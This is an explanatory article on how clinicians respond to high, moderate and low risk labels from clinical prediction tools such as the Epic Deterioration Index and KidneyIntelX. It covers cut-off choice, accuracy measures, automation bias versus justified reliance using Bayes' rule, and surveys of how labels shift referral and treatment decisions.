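# How clinicians respond to high, moderate and low risk labels from AI tools

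## How a risk score becomes a high, moderate or low label

Hospitals and clinics use prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of a particular event, such as collapsing on the ward within the next day or losing kidney function over the next five years. A prediction model is a formula, fitted to the records of earlier patients, that turns facts about a new patient into a number. Some models are points systems that a nurse can add up on paper. Others are built with machine learning, in which a program searches old records for the patterns that best separate patients who had the event from those who did not.

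The risk score is the number the model produces. It may be a probability or points on a scale, and 60 points out of 100 need not mean a 60% chance of the outcome. Clinicians often work with a coarser risk label, such as high, moderate or low, or red, amber or green. The tool's maker or the hospital chooses the cut-offs, the scores at which the label changes. The label usually comes with a response protocol, a set of actions such as a bedside review or a referral to a specialist. Only the step from data to score is prediction. People choose the cut-offs and the actions, so two hospitals with the same software can label the same score differently or respond to it differently.

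### From the record to the bedside

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, made by Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital in California set it up on four general medical wards. Every 15 minutes, the software takes 31 clinical measures from the patient's record and puts them through a logistic regression, a formula that weights each measure, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. This is the risk that the patient will have a call to the rapid response team (the hospital's emergency squad for ward patients), a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest, or will die. The output is a score from 0 to 100.

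Stanford used a single cut-off of 65. When a patient's score reached it, the patient's nurse and physician received an automatic alert with instructions to hold a short structured meeting and go through a checklist of possible reasons for the decline. They were to consider preventive steps, but the protocol required no particular treatment. About 8% of patients on these wards reached 65 at some point in their stay. Scores below 65 triggered no message, so in practice the absence of an alert served as the low label.

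KidneyIntelX, a blood test from the company Renalytix, makes predictions over a much longer period. It predicts whether adults with type 2 diabetes and early-stage kidney disease will have markedly worse kidneys within five years. Chan, Nadkarni and colleagues (2021), in *Derivation and validation of a machine learning risk score*, built it from the stored blood and health records of 1,146 patients at two American medical centres. The inputs that contributed most were three blood proteins, estimated kidney filtration rate, urine albumin and systolic blood pressure. The model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It gives a probability, which Chan and colleagues rescaled to a score from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. Scores of 5 to 45 are labelled low, 50 to 85 intermediate, and 90 to 100 high.

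At the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, clinicians received the KidneyIntelX risk category in a test report, along with a care pathway that the health system had approved (Tokita, Vega and colleagues, 2022, *Real World Evidence and Clinical Utility of KidneyIntelX*). The pathway covered how often to see the patient, whether to refer, and which drugs to start or increase. Mount Sinai's *From Bench to Bedside* adds that the report also shows the numerical score. Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Renalytix, describe the intended responses in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of a prognostic risk assessment*. Patients labelled high risk are meant to get the most intensive therapy, referral to a kidney specialist, or both. Those labelled intermediate are meant to get checks at least twice a year and the drugs that guidelines recommend, while those labelled low continue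 their current treatment with a yearly check. Tokita and colleagues were therefore observing how physicians responded to a label and treatment advice together.

*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes the third tool, a traffic-light alert system developed for the general wards of a hospital in Wigan, in north-west England. The tool uses a Cox model, a standard method for estimating how soon an event will happen, and recalculates the risk as new vital signs and laboratory results reach the record. It produces a score without units. A score of 50 triggers an amber alert and a score of 80 triggers a red one. Joshi and colleagues suggest closer monitoring for amber and an emergency response for red.

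A label can also appear as a colour in a patient list. Duke University's three hospitals in North Carolina use another Epic model, which estimates the risk that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. In *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record*, Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020) describe a column in the clinician's patient list that shows the score from 0 to 100, coloured red, yellow or green, and refreshes every four hours. Clinicians get no alert, so they are supposed to notice the red scores and discuss those patients with the case manager, who arranges the discharge.

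### What the accuracy figures mean

Studies of these tools often report four measures. Sensitivity (or recall) is the share of patients flagged by the tool among those who go on to have the event. Specificity is the share of patients not flagged among those who don't have the event. Positive predictive value (or precision) is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event. Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match the actual event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event.

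Chan and colleagues set aside 460 patients to validate KidneyIntelX. The test labeled 17% of them high risk, 37% intermediate and 46% low, and kidney function declined in 61%, 22% and 10% of those groups, respectively. At the same rates, 170 of 1,000 similar patients would be labeled high risk, 370 intermediate and 460 low, and kidney function would decline in about 104, 81 and 46 of them.

| Label | Patients | Decline within 5 years | Do not |
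|---|---|---|---|
| High | 170 | about 104 | about 66 |
| Intermediate | 370 | about 81 | about 289 |
| Low | 460 | about 46 | about 414 |

The positive predictive value is the most useful figure for a clinician holding a report marked high. It is 61% (104 of 170), so about two in five patients labeled high do not decline. Reading down the table gives the sensitivity, which is 45%, because only 104 of the about 231 patients in 1,000 who decline had a high label. The low group has a small rate of decline, but it is large enough to include 46 of the patients who decline, or about a fifth. Specificity is about 91% (703 of the 769 patients who do not decline), slightly below the 93% that Chan and colleagues report.

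These percentages come from fairly small numbers of patients. The high group in the validation cohort had fewer than 80 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who declined runs from 50% to 71%. More than a third of the cohort also lacked a urine albumin measurement, so Chan and colleagues filled in a standard value. The test did better among patients with a real measurement, with 69% of the high group declining.

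Calibration is harder to judge from a label, as the kidney test shows. Chan and colleagues found that observed risk rose in step with predicted risk, with a slope of 1.0 in the validation cohort, and took this as good calibration. But a slope of 1 shows only that the estimates rise at the right rate, and they could still all be too low. The low label went only to patients with a predicted risk under 6.1%, yet kidney function declined in 10% of them. The confidence interval was 6% to 14%, so the gap could be due to chance.

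### Where to put the cut-off

Moving a cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. Chan and colleagues report what would have happened in the validation cohort if "high" had begun one step lower or one step higher on the scale:

| "High" begins at | Share of patients labelled high | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 21% | 50% | 88% | 55% |
| 90 (the cut-off in use) | 17% | 45% | 93% | 61% |
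| 95 | 12% | 31% | 96% | 70% |

Every row uses the same model. A stricter cut-off makes the high label more reliable, but it also leaves more of the patients who will decline without that label. No cut-off is inherently correct, and developers and hospitals have chosen theirs in quite different ways.

One way to choose a cut-off is to look at accuracy alone. Stanford chose 65 because a local validation study had found the best balance of precision and recall there, at 20% each, so four in five alerts are false and four in five deteriorations occur without an alert. The Wigan team also started from accuracy but put precision first. British hospitals already use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a points system based on vital signs in which a total of 7 calls for an emergency response. Joshi and colleagues calculated that a cut-off of about 20 on their own scale would match NEWS2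 at 7, but it would have produced too many alerts, so they chose 50 and 80. During three months of live use, 60% of red alerts were correct, against 16% for NEWS2 at 7 or above, but red alerts caught only 14% of deteriorations, against 38% for NEWS2. Joshi and colleagues therefore propose the traffic light as an addition to NEWS2 for now.

Duke based its cut-offs on staff capacity. Case managers and clinicians estimated that they could do something extra for about a quarter of all discharges, so Gallagher and colleagues coloured the top quarter of scores red, the next quarter yellow and the rest green. "High" therefore started at 21 on the 0 to 100 scale, and a red label means that the patient is in the quarter for whom the hospital has time. The makers of KidneyIntelX also used fixed shares, taking the top 15% and bottom 45% of the patients on whom they developed the test. These shares can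 change when the same cut-offs are applied to new patients. Tokita and colleagues found 12% of patients in the high group in routine use at Mount Sinai. Duke's working group reviews its cut-offs every three months for this reason, though they held steady in the first two years.

A third approach weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a missed event does harm M, a needless response does harm F, and the response works. For a patient whose probability of the event is p, doing nothing causes an average harm of pM and responding causes an average harm of (1 − p)F. Responding is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p exceeds F/(F + M). The cut-off is therefore 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad. The same formula can be used to find the ratio implied by an existing cut-off. The high label of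 KidneyIntelX starts at a predicted probability of 30.2%, which would be the right cut-off if a miss were about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Chan and colleagues did not derive it that way, but any cut-off on a probability implies some such ratio.

How serious each error is depends on the setting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorised a version of the kidney test in 2023, considered both kinds mild in its *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for KidneyIntelX.dkd*. A patient wrongly labelled low risk remains under a physician's care and keeps the standard treatment, while a patient wrongly labelled high risk gets somewhat more intensive management that carries little risk. On a hospital ward, errors can do more harm and staff have less time to respond. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*,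 point out that a tool that misses deterioration can give staff a false sense of security. Staff are likely to ignore a tool that raises many false alarms, and if they do respond, it draws nurses and intensive care beds away from patients who need them more.

Wherever the cut-off lies, some patients will score close to it, and their label will depend partly on chance. Renalytix simulated for the FDA how ordinary measurement error would affect the labels of 657 patients. Of the patients labelled low, 11% moved to moderate, as did 14.5% of those labelled high. None moved from low to high. A patient's test report does not show whether the label would change if the blood test were repeated.

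### One word, several probabilities

Put side by side, the high labels of these tools have little in common except the word.

| Tool | "High" begins at | Event and time span | How often the high label was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidneyIntelX (Chan and colleagues) | 90 | Marked kidney decline, 5 years | 61% |
| Wigan traffic light, red (Joshi and colleagues) | 80 | Intensive care or death, 24 hours | 60%, later 39% |
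| Epic readmission score (Gallagher and colleagues) | 21 | Return to hospital, 30 days | 22–25% |
| Epic Deterioration Index (Edelson and colleagues) | 54 | Intensive care or death on the ward, 24 hours | 14.5% |

The last row comes from a comparison of six ward scores across nearly 363,000 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. To compare the scores fairly, Edelson and colleagues gave each one "moderate" and "high" cut-offs that matched those of the original National Early Warning Score. For the Epic index, these were 41 and 54. The high cut-off had a specificity of 98.4%, but about six out of seven high readings were false alarms. Deterioration within 24 hours is rare, so even a small error rate among the many stable patients produces more false alarms than true ones. At the moderate cut-off, the positive predictive value was 6.3%. A ward patient labelled "moderate" was therefore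 less likely to have the predicted event than a kidney patient labelled "low", of whom 10% did. Both labels can be reasonable because the ward event is hours away and the kidney event years away, and a 6% chance of intensive care by tomorrow deserves attention. But clinicians cannot work out the probability from the label alone.

The same score on the same tool can get different labels. A patient who scores 60 on the Epic index is above the high-risk cut-off that Edelson and colleagues used, but would not have set off an alert at Stanford. The 14.5% figure counts each reading separately. When hospital stays are counted instead, about 24% of the patients who ever reached 54 went on to deteriorate.

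Even when the cut-off stays the same, how often a label is right can vary. Edelson and colleagues found that eCARTv5, a machine-learning score that some of them had helped to develop, was right 23.3% of the time at its high cut-off of 97. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) reports 14.2% for the same cut-off in a different set of hospitals. In Wigan, when Joshi and colleagues extended their evaluation to September 2025, the precision of red alerts was 39% instead of 60%. They describe the performance as consistent, and the score did keep its advantage over NEWS2 (39% against 11%). But a nurse who had learned over the first winter that red alerts were right 60% of the time would have been trusting them too much.

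KidneyIntelX has changed in a similar way. The version that the FDA authorised uses the three blood proteins with fewer clinical inputs and predicts a narrower outcome, a lasting fall of at least 40% in kidney filtration. During follow-up, 4.6% of the low group, 16.7% of the moderate group and 41.8% of the high group reached that outcome. Many patients had less than five years of follow-up, and correcting for this raises the estimate for the high group to 66.9%. The review *Artificial intelligence in chronic kidney disease management* (2025) reports rates of 3%, 11% and 26% for the low, intermediate and high groups in a large trial of a diabetes drug. A high label on a kidney report has therefore meant anything from a one-in-four to a two-in-three chance of decline, depending on the version of the test, the patients and how the rate was calculated.

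### Why some people prefer three categories

Some clinicians and patients want risk labels even though they contain less information than scores, partly because labels are quicker to read. Gallagher and colleagues chose a display whose colours let staff pick out the highest-risk patients from a long list at a glance.

Another reason for using labels is that many people find percentages hard to use. Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, interviewed 22 general practitioners (GPs) in England and 23 people who had lived with depression about how to present the results of prediction models. Some in both groups thought that low, medium and high were enough. One patient said that people "glaze over" when told they have a 63% chance of something, and one GP thought that more levels would confuse people. Several liked the idea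 of a traffic light, although one person worried about how being "red" would affect an anxious patient.

Most of the GPs also found broad categories vague, and wanted to be able to explain what "high" meant if a patient asked. Both groups tended to prefer "one in ten" to "10%", because people could picture themselves among the ten, and everyone found pictures useful. Overall, they preferred to have the category first, with the number available for those who want it. GPs also used the number when a result fell close to a treatment cut-off, for instance on the standard British calculator of heart disease risk. Most of them would then ask what the patient wanted. With only a label, they would not know that the result was borderline.

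These interviews were about explaining risk to a patient in a ten-minute appointment, which is a different task from deciding which of 20 ward patients to see first. What people say they prefer is also weak evidence of how they decide. The patients were firm that there was little use in hearing they were at high risk of relapse without a plan, a point that concerns the response protocol more than the format.

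## What automation bias is, and how it differs from reasonable trust

Automation bias occurs when a clinician gives a label such as "high risk" more weight than the tool's reliability warrants, and so makes errors they would otherwise have avoided. Relying on a tool that is usually right is reasonable trust, even if it sometimes leads to a mistake. A mistake the clinician would have made without the tool doesn't count as automation bias either, because the tool did not cause it.

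### From the cockpit to the clinic

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people use automated flight systems, and described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the machine's output as a shortcut and stop looking at the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, still quotes this as the formal definition.

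*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They had to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. Skitka told this half that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those. Even so, students with the aid did slightly better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

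Skitka's group named the two kinds of error commission and omission, terms that researchers still use. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease care, cites an example in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a quarter of cases, and needless heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no warning. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing system and a list of medicines for each patient, one of which could do serious harm. Students prescribed the harmful medicine 47% of the time when they had no alerts and 8% of the time when a correct alert appeared. When the alert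 system was on but failed to flag the medicine, they prescribed it 77% of the time.

Medical researchers took up the idea gradually. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare and defined the bias as a tendency to over-rely on automation. For a thesis chapter on the same subject, Goddard screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, about a third of them from aviation. Most of the medical papers were about computer-aided reading of scans and heart tracings, and they contained very little on risk labels.

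### Complacency, anchoring, alert fatigue and discounting

Complacency is the closest of several terms for errors that resemble automation bias. It means watching a system too little because it has usually worked. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this could happen with a tool that estimates cancer risk. A tool that has been reliable processes data from a patient unlike those it was trained on and reports a low risk with high confidence. A busy clinician does not question the result and stops considering alternatives.

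Researchers disagree about where complacency ends and automation bias begins. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Skitka counts both as automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), tried to join the two lines of research by explaining both complacency and automation bias through attention. It found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Skitka's broader usage suits risk labels better, because a mistaken low-risk label is both wrong advice and a missing warning.

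Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first figure or impression, whether or not it came from a machine. For example, an emergency doctor who reads "probable panic attack" in a colleague's note might keep to that diagnosis even as the patient's oxygen level falls. A risk label can have the same effect if the clinician sees it first. But clinicians who have already anchored on their own impression are likely to resist a label that conflicts with it.

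Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after seeing many that didn't matter. For example, a doctor who has dismissed 20 irrelevant drug interaction warnings in a morning may then dismiss the one that matters. Lyell and colleagues note that clinicians often override drug alerts.

Discounting means giving an output less weight than its accuracy supports. Alert fatigue is one cause, but a doctor can also discount a tool on the first day of using it. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed Swedish doctors and medical students photographs of children's eardrums. In a typical case of discounting, a doctor would mistake an ear with fluid behind the drum for a healthy one, see the AI's correct suggestion and keep the wrong answer. Participants kept a wrong answer in this way 746 times.

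### Why people rely too much on a machine

Of the several explanations researchers have proposed, the best supported is that people save effort by checking less when a machine seems to be checking for them. The students in the prescribing experiment had a drug reference built into the system. Lyell and colleagues told them that alerts could be wrong and that they should trust the reference if the two disagreed. Students looked up the harmful medicine 47% of the time with alerts switched off, but only 15% of the time when alerts were on and none appeared for that medicine. In scenarios where they used the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones.

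The students still looked up the harmless medicine behind a false alert about half the time, so the alerts seem to have directed their attention as well as reduced their effort. Because Lyell and colleagues controlled the alerts, the study is good evidence that alerts change how people check. It is very plausible that less checking led to more errors, but the study shows only a correlation because it did not control how much the students checked. Even among students who looked up the harmful medicine when the system had failed to flag it, 46% still prescribed it.

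Another explanation for over-reliance is that people treat the machine as an authority. Goddard considers misplaced trust possibly the strongest cause, and cites an experiment in which people were inclined to trust an automated aid over a human one. But the students in Skitka's simulator underrated their aid. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, and they still followed it even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be perfect.

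Skitka then gave other students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power station, in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each source was. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer, though they leaned towards whichever source recommended action when doing nothing looked dangerous. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and then siding with the computer. That conclusion fits the prescribing results, but the scenarios are weaker evidence about doctors, who are rarely told how reliable both sources are and may well defer to a tool with a strong reputation.

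People may also shift responsibility to the machine. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but Skitka asked them after the task, so they may have been describing what they had done. Goddard found two experiments in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced over-reliance, and one in which it did not. These experiments give the idea some support, though it is mixed and indirect.

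Time pressure has the least evidence behind it. Goddard found only one study, in aviation, suggesting that it makes people rely more on automation. Lyell and colleagues set no time limit and their students still over-relied, so over-reliance can occur without time pressure, although time pressure may make it worse. Evidence on workload is also unclear. When students had eight medicines to prescribe instead of three, the share of time they spent on the reference fell from 34% to 20%, but they did not make more errors caused by over-reliance.

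Finally, checking the advice may take too much effort. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed earlier studies and found the bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify. This challenged the usual view in aviation research that over-reliance comes from doing several tasks at once. The link between the bias and hard-to-verify advice comes from comparing different studies, so other differences between them could explain it.

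Risk labels are extremely hard to check. A nurse who gets a red alert can examine the patient, but nobody can check today whether a patient's kidneys will be worse in five years. The aviation experiments had a simple standard for error, because anyone who followed the aid when a perfectly accurate gauge contradicted it was wrong. Clinicians have no such gauge for a patient's future, so they need a different standard for how much trust is reasonable.

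### How far a label should move a clinician

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives that standard. Suppose a clinician thinks a patient has a 20% risk of deteriorating. A tool with 86% sensitivity and 78% specificity then labels the patient high or low risk.

Of 1,000 patients like this one, 200 will deteriorate. The tool labels 172 of them high and 28 low. Of the 800 who will not deteriorate, it labels 176 high and 624 low. So 172 of the 348 patients with a high label deteriorate (49%), as do 28 of the 652 with a low label (4%). A clinician who initially estimated the risk at 20% should raise that estimate to about 49% after a high label and lower it to about 4% after a low one.

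The calculation is shorter with odds, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the label appears among patients who have the event than among those who do not. For the high label it is 0.86 ÷ 0.22, or about 3.9. For the low label it is 0.14 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.18. The same label should leave clinicians with different estimates if they started from different ones:

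| Clinician's estimate before | After a high label | After a low label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1% |
| 20% | 49% | 4% |
| 50% | 80% | 15% |

In this example, a high label supports multiplying the odds by about four, which raises a 20% risk estimate to about 50%. Moving that far is justified reliance, and moving further is over-reliance. A clinician who goes from 20% to 70% has over-relied on the label, multiplying the odds by about nine. One who goes from 20% to 30% has discounted it, multiplying them by less than two. A large change in the estimate is not in itself a sign of over-reliance, since the evidence here more than doubles the risk.

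The benchmark applies only if the accuracy figures hold for patients like the one in question and the label adds something the clinician has not already taken into account. Accuracy can vary a good deal between hospitals and even between months. If the clinician's 20% already reflects the fast pulse and low blood pressure that raised the patient's score, then moving all the way to 49% counts those signs twice. If the clinician has already used all the same facts in the same way, the estimate should stay at 20%. So 49% will usually be too high for a clinician who has just examined the patient.

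### When a label that is usually right is wrong

Suppose the same clinician refers patients whose risk is above 30%. Without the tool, they would not refer this patient. The high label raises their estimate to 49%, so they refer the patient, who turns out not to have needed the referral. The label led to an error the clinician would otherwise have avoided.

This is still not automation bias, because the clinician gave the label the weight it deserved. At 49%, about half of such referrals will be unnecessary, but the clinician accepts that because a missed case would be worse. Anyone who calls the decision biased because of its outcome is using information the clinician did not have.

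A clinician who acts on a risk label alone, despite having information that undermines it, is over-relying on it. Suppose a nurse typed a breathing rate of 61 instead of 16, and the mistake pushed the patient's score over the cut-off. If the clinician noticed the mistake but still referred the patient only because of the label, that would be over-reliance. It is harder to judge a clinician who never checked. If such mistakes are common and a glance at the chart would reveal them, not checking is also over-reliance, the kind Skitka observed. If they are very rare and checking takes half an hour, it may be reasonable to skip the check.

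Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, distinguishes reasonable trust from automation bias by the clinician's habits. In calibrated reliance, clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the output as one piece of evidence and look into any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, they start from the output and defer to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale and does not claim that anyone has observed clinicians of either type. The calibrated habits are sensible, but it is too strict to define bias as their absence, because deferring to a tool can be the best decision available when the tool is much more accurate than the clinician and checking is impossible.

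A wrong output does not always lead to harm. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that a mistaken diagnosis can still prompt a clinician to run a test or arrange an early follow-up that helps the patient. An experiment that only lets clinicians accept or reject the AI's answer cannot detect this benefit or show when clinicians follow part of the advice.

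### Why counting changed answers is not enough

Researchers often measure over-reliance by counting how often clinicians change their answer after seeing the tool's output. Goddard calls changes from a right answer to a wrong one the clearest measure of automation bias, and found four studies in which they occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. These figures are hard to interpret without also counting changes from wrong to right. In the study with the 6% figure, doctors changed from wrong to right in 12% of cases. In another, 7% of cases went from right to wrong, but the overall share of correct answers still rose from 29% to 50%.

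Even a clinician with no bias will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. Of the 1,000 patients in the example above, 200 will deteriorate. Without the tool, a clinician who refers at any risk over 30% refers nobody and misses all 200. With it, the clinician refers the 348 patients with a high label, which changes 172 decisions from wrong to right and 176 from right to wrong. So a clinician who follows Bayes' rule exactly gives up a right answer for a wrong one in nearly 18% of cases, more than in any of Goddard's four studies. Correct decisions fall slightly, from 800 to 796, but the clinician is still better off with the tool because misses fall from 200 to 28 and each miss does more harm than a needless referral.

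A study therefore needs a baseline without AI, to show which errors people would have made anyway. Goddard pooled four experiments, three on heart tracings and one on medication orders, that compared people who received wrong computer output with people who worked without it. Those who received the wrong output made the error that matched it in 54% of cases (231 of 427), and those without it made the same error in 42% (172 of 407), so only 12 of the 54 percentage points can be attributed to the computer. The pooled estimate was a 26% relative increase in the risk of error from wrong advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

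Researchers also need to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant them. In the eardrum study, 259 doctors and medical students judged 21 photographs on their own and then judged them again with the suggestions of a supposed AI. One of the researchers had made up the suggestions, so that 18 were right and three were wrong. Hedman and colleagues recorded every combination of first answer, suggestion and final answer:

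| AI suggestion | First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 784 | 746 |
| Wrong | Right | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

On the three photographs where the AI was wrong, its suggestions lowered the share of correct answers from 41% to 25%, and participants gave up 174 of their 322 correct first answers. But they also corrected 784 errors when the suggestion was right, and their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. Following the AI every time would have raised it to 86%, so overall they relied on the AI too little.

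The table also contains 284 cases in which people gave up a correct answer although the AI agreed with it. The AI's suggestion is unlikely to have caused those changes. People sometimes change their minds when they see a difficult photograph again, and some of the 174 changes after a wrong suggestion must have happened for the same reason. Probably not many did, since participants gave up only 9% of their correct answers when the AI agreed with them and 54% when it disagreed. But the three photographs with wrong suggestions were also harder, so the comparison isn't exact. A group that judged the photographs twice without AI would have shown how often people change correct answers anyway.

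Hedman and colleagues measure over-reliance by dividing the number of correct answers that participants gave up after a wrong suggestion by the number they kept (174 to 148, or 1.2). They count values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The most experienced doctors fell below that threshold, with a ratio of 0.9, even though their accuracy on the three photographs dropped from 56% to 36%. Bias can begin well below a ratio of 1, which is the point at which people give up half of their correct answers.

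Participants also had no information about the AI's accuracy, so they could not work out how far to trust it. To separate bias from justified reliance, researchers should tell clinicians how accurate the tool is or let them learn it from experience. They should also ask clinicians for a probability before and after they see the output, and compare the change with the one Bayes' rule gives.

Lyell and Coiera found in 2017 that few studies had reported a statistical test of automation bias against a control condition. In 2026, Sánchez judged that the evidence of harm from relying on AI still came from single studies or weak designs and did not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

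## Whether labels change referral, monitoring and treatment decisions

Physicians who see a high risk label are more likely to refer the patient, prescribe protective drugs and plan extra check-ups than physicians who see no label. Most of the evidence comes from studies of two blood tests for people with type 2 diabetes, and the makers of the tests paid for most of it. These studies measure fairly well how much a label changes decisions, but they can't separate justified reliance on the label from automation bias.

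### The KidneyIntelX survey

In *A Kidney Diagnostic's Impact on Physician Decision-making in Diabetic Kidney Disease*, Datar, Ramakrishnan and Chong (2022) surveyed 401 primary care physicians in the United States in late 2020. They used a conjoint design, which varies several facts about hypothetical patients at once to estimate how much each fact affects the decision. Each profile listed the patient's age, blood pressure, urine albumin, estimated kidney filtration rate and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar), along with either a KidneyIntelX result of low, moderate or high risk or no test. The survey called KidneyIntelX "Test X" so that the brand would not influence the physicians' answers.

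These attributes can be combined to describe 972 different patients. Datar and colleagues chose 42 of these so that each attribute varied independently of the others, and showed eight to each physician. A high-risk label therefore appeared with a healthy filtration rate about as often as with a poor one. This let them separate the effect of the label from the effect of the sickness, which is hard in real life because the sickest patients tend to get the high-risk labels.

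For each patient, physicians said whether they would refer to a nephrologist (a kidney specialist), prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor (a diabetes drug that also protects the kidneys), and double the dose of losartan, a blood pressure drug. Compared with no test, a high-risk label multiplied the odds of referral by 2.47, of prescribing the SGLT2 inhibitor by 1.64 and of doubling the losartan dose by 1.49. The resulting change in the percentage of physicians who act depends on how many would have acted without the test. For example, an odds ratio of 2.47 would raise a 10% referral rate to about 22%, and a 30% rate to about 51%.

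The effect on referral was about as large as that of a serious laboratory finding, a urine albumin of about 850 mg/g instead of 15, which multiplied the odds of referral by 2.08. A filtration rate of about 37 instead of 80 multiplied the odds by 5.73.

Datar and colleagues also ranked the six attributes by relative importance, and the test came second in all three decisions. For each attribute, they took the difference in log odds between the levels that most and least encouraged a decision, then divided it by the total for all six attributes. For referral, the difference for filtration rate is ln 5.73, or 1.75. For the test it is ln (2.47 ÷ 0.82), or 1.10, because a low label had an odds ratio of 0.82. The six differences add up to about 4.11, which gives filtration rate 42% of the importance and the test 27%. The test had 23% for the SGLT2 inhibitor, behind HbA1c with 52%, and 13% for losartan,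 behind blood pressure with 62%.

Such percentages depend on the patient profiles researchers create. Guidelines advise referral when the filtration rate falls below 30, but no profile went below 36. If the survey had included a few patients below 30, filtration rate would probably have accounted for a larger percentage and the test for a smaller one. Datar and colleagues stress that the test mattered more than filtration rate or urine albumin in both drug decisions. But filtration rate had no significant effect on either decision, so even a small effect from the test could have been enough to exceed it.

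A bigger difficulty is that the survey included a table of recommended actions for each result alongside the profiles. For a high result, the recommendations were to raise drugs such as losartan to the highest tolerated dose, strongly consider an SGLT2 inhibitor and refer the patient to a nephrologist, which covers all three decisions in the survey. For a low result, the recommendation was to keep the current treatment. The odds ratios therefore measure the combined effect of the label and the recommendations, and a physician who said yes may have believed the prediction or just followed the table. Physicians clearly didn't follow the table mechanically, since HbA1c had a much larger effect than the label on who would get an SGLT2 inhibitor.

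### The PromarkerD survey

PromarkerD, made by the Australian company Proteomics International, is a blood test that predicts diabetic kidney disease up to four years ahead. It combines three blood proteins with the patient's age, kidney filtration rate and HDL cholesterol, and gives a low, moderate or high result. In *Evaluation of the clinical utility of the PromarkerD in-vitro test*, Fusfeld, Murphy and colleagues (2022) studied it with nearly the same survey, again using 42 profiles and giving each physician eight. They surveyed 203 primary care physicians and 197 endocrinologists, the specialists who treat diabetes.

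They imagined patients who were taking lisinopril (another blood pressure drug) and ibuprofen (a painkiller that can harm the kidneys). For each patient, they decided whether to monitor more often, prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor, double the lisinopril or replace the ibuprofen. The table gives the odds ratios from both surveys, compared with no test, with 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes 1, the label may have had no effect.

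| Test | Decision | Low label | Moderate label | High label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidneyIntelX | Refer to nephrologist | 0.82 (0.65–1.03) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | 2.47 (1.99–3.08) |
| KidneyIntelX | Prescribe SGLT2 inhibitor | 0.80 (0.64–1.01) | 1.25 (0.99–1.59) | 1.64 (1.29–2.08) |
| KidneyIntelX | Double losartan | 0.88 (0.69–1.11) | 1.07 (0.85–1.34) | 1.49 (1.17–1.89) |
| PromarkerD | Monitor more often | 0.48 (0.37–0.64) | 1.57 (1.15–2.13) | 2.56 (1.90–3.45) |
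| PromarkerD | Prescribe SGLT2 inhibitor | 0.70 (0.56–0.88) | 1.50 (1.19–1.90) | 1.98 (1.56–2.52) |
| PromarkerD | Double lisinopril | not significant | not significant | 1.48 (1.17–1.87) |
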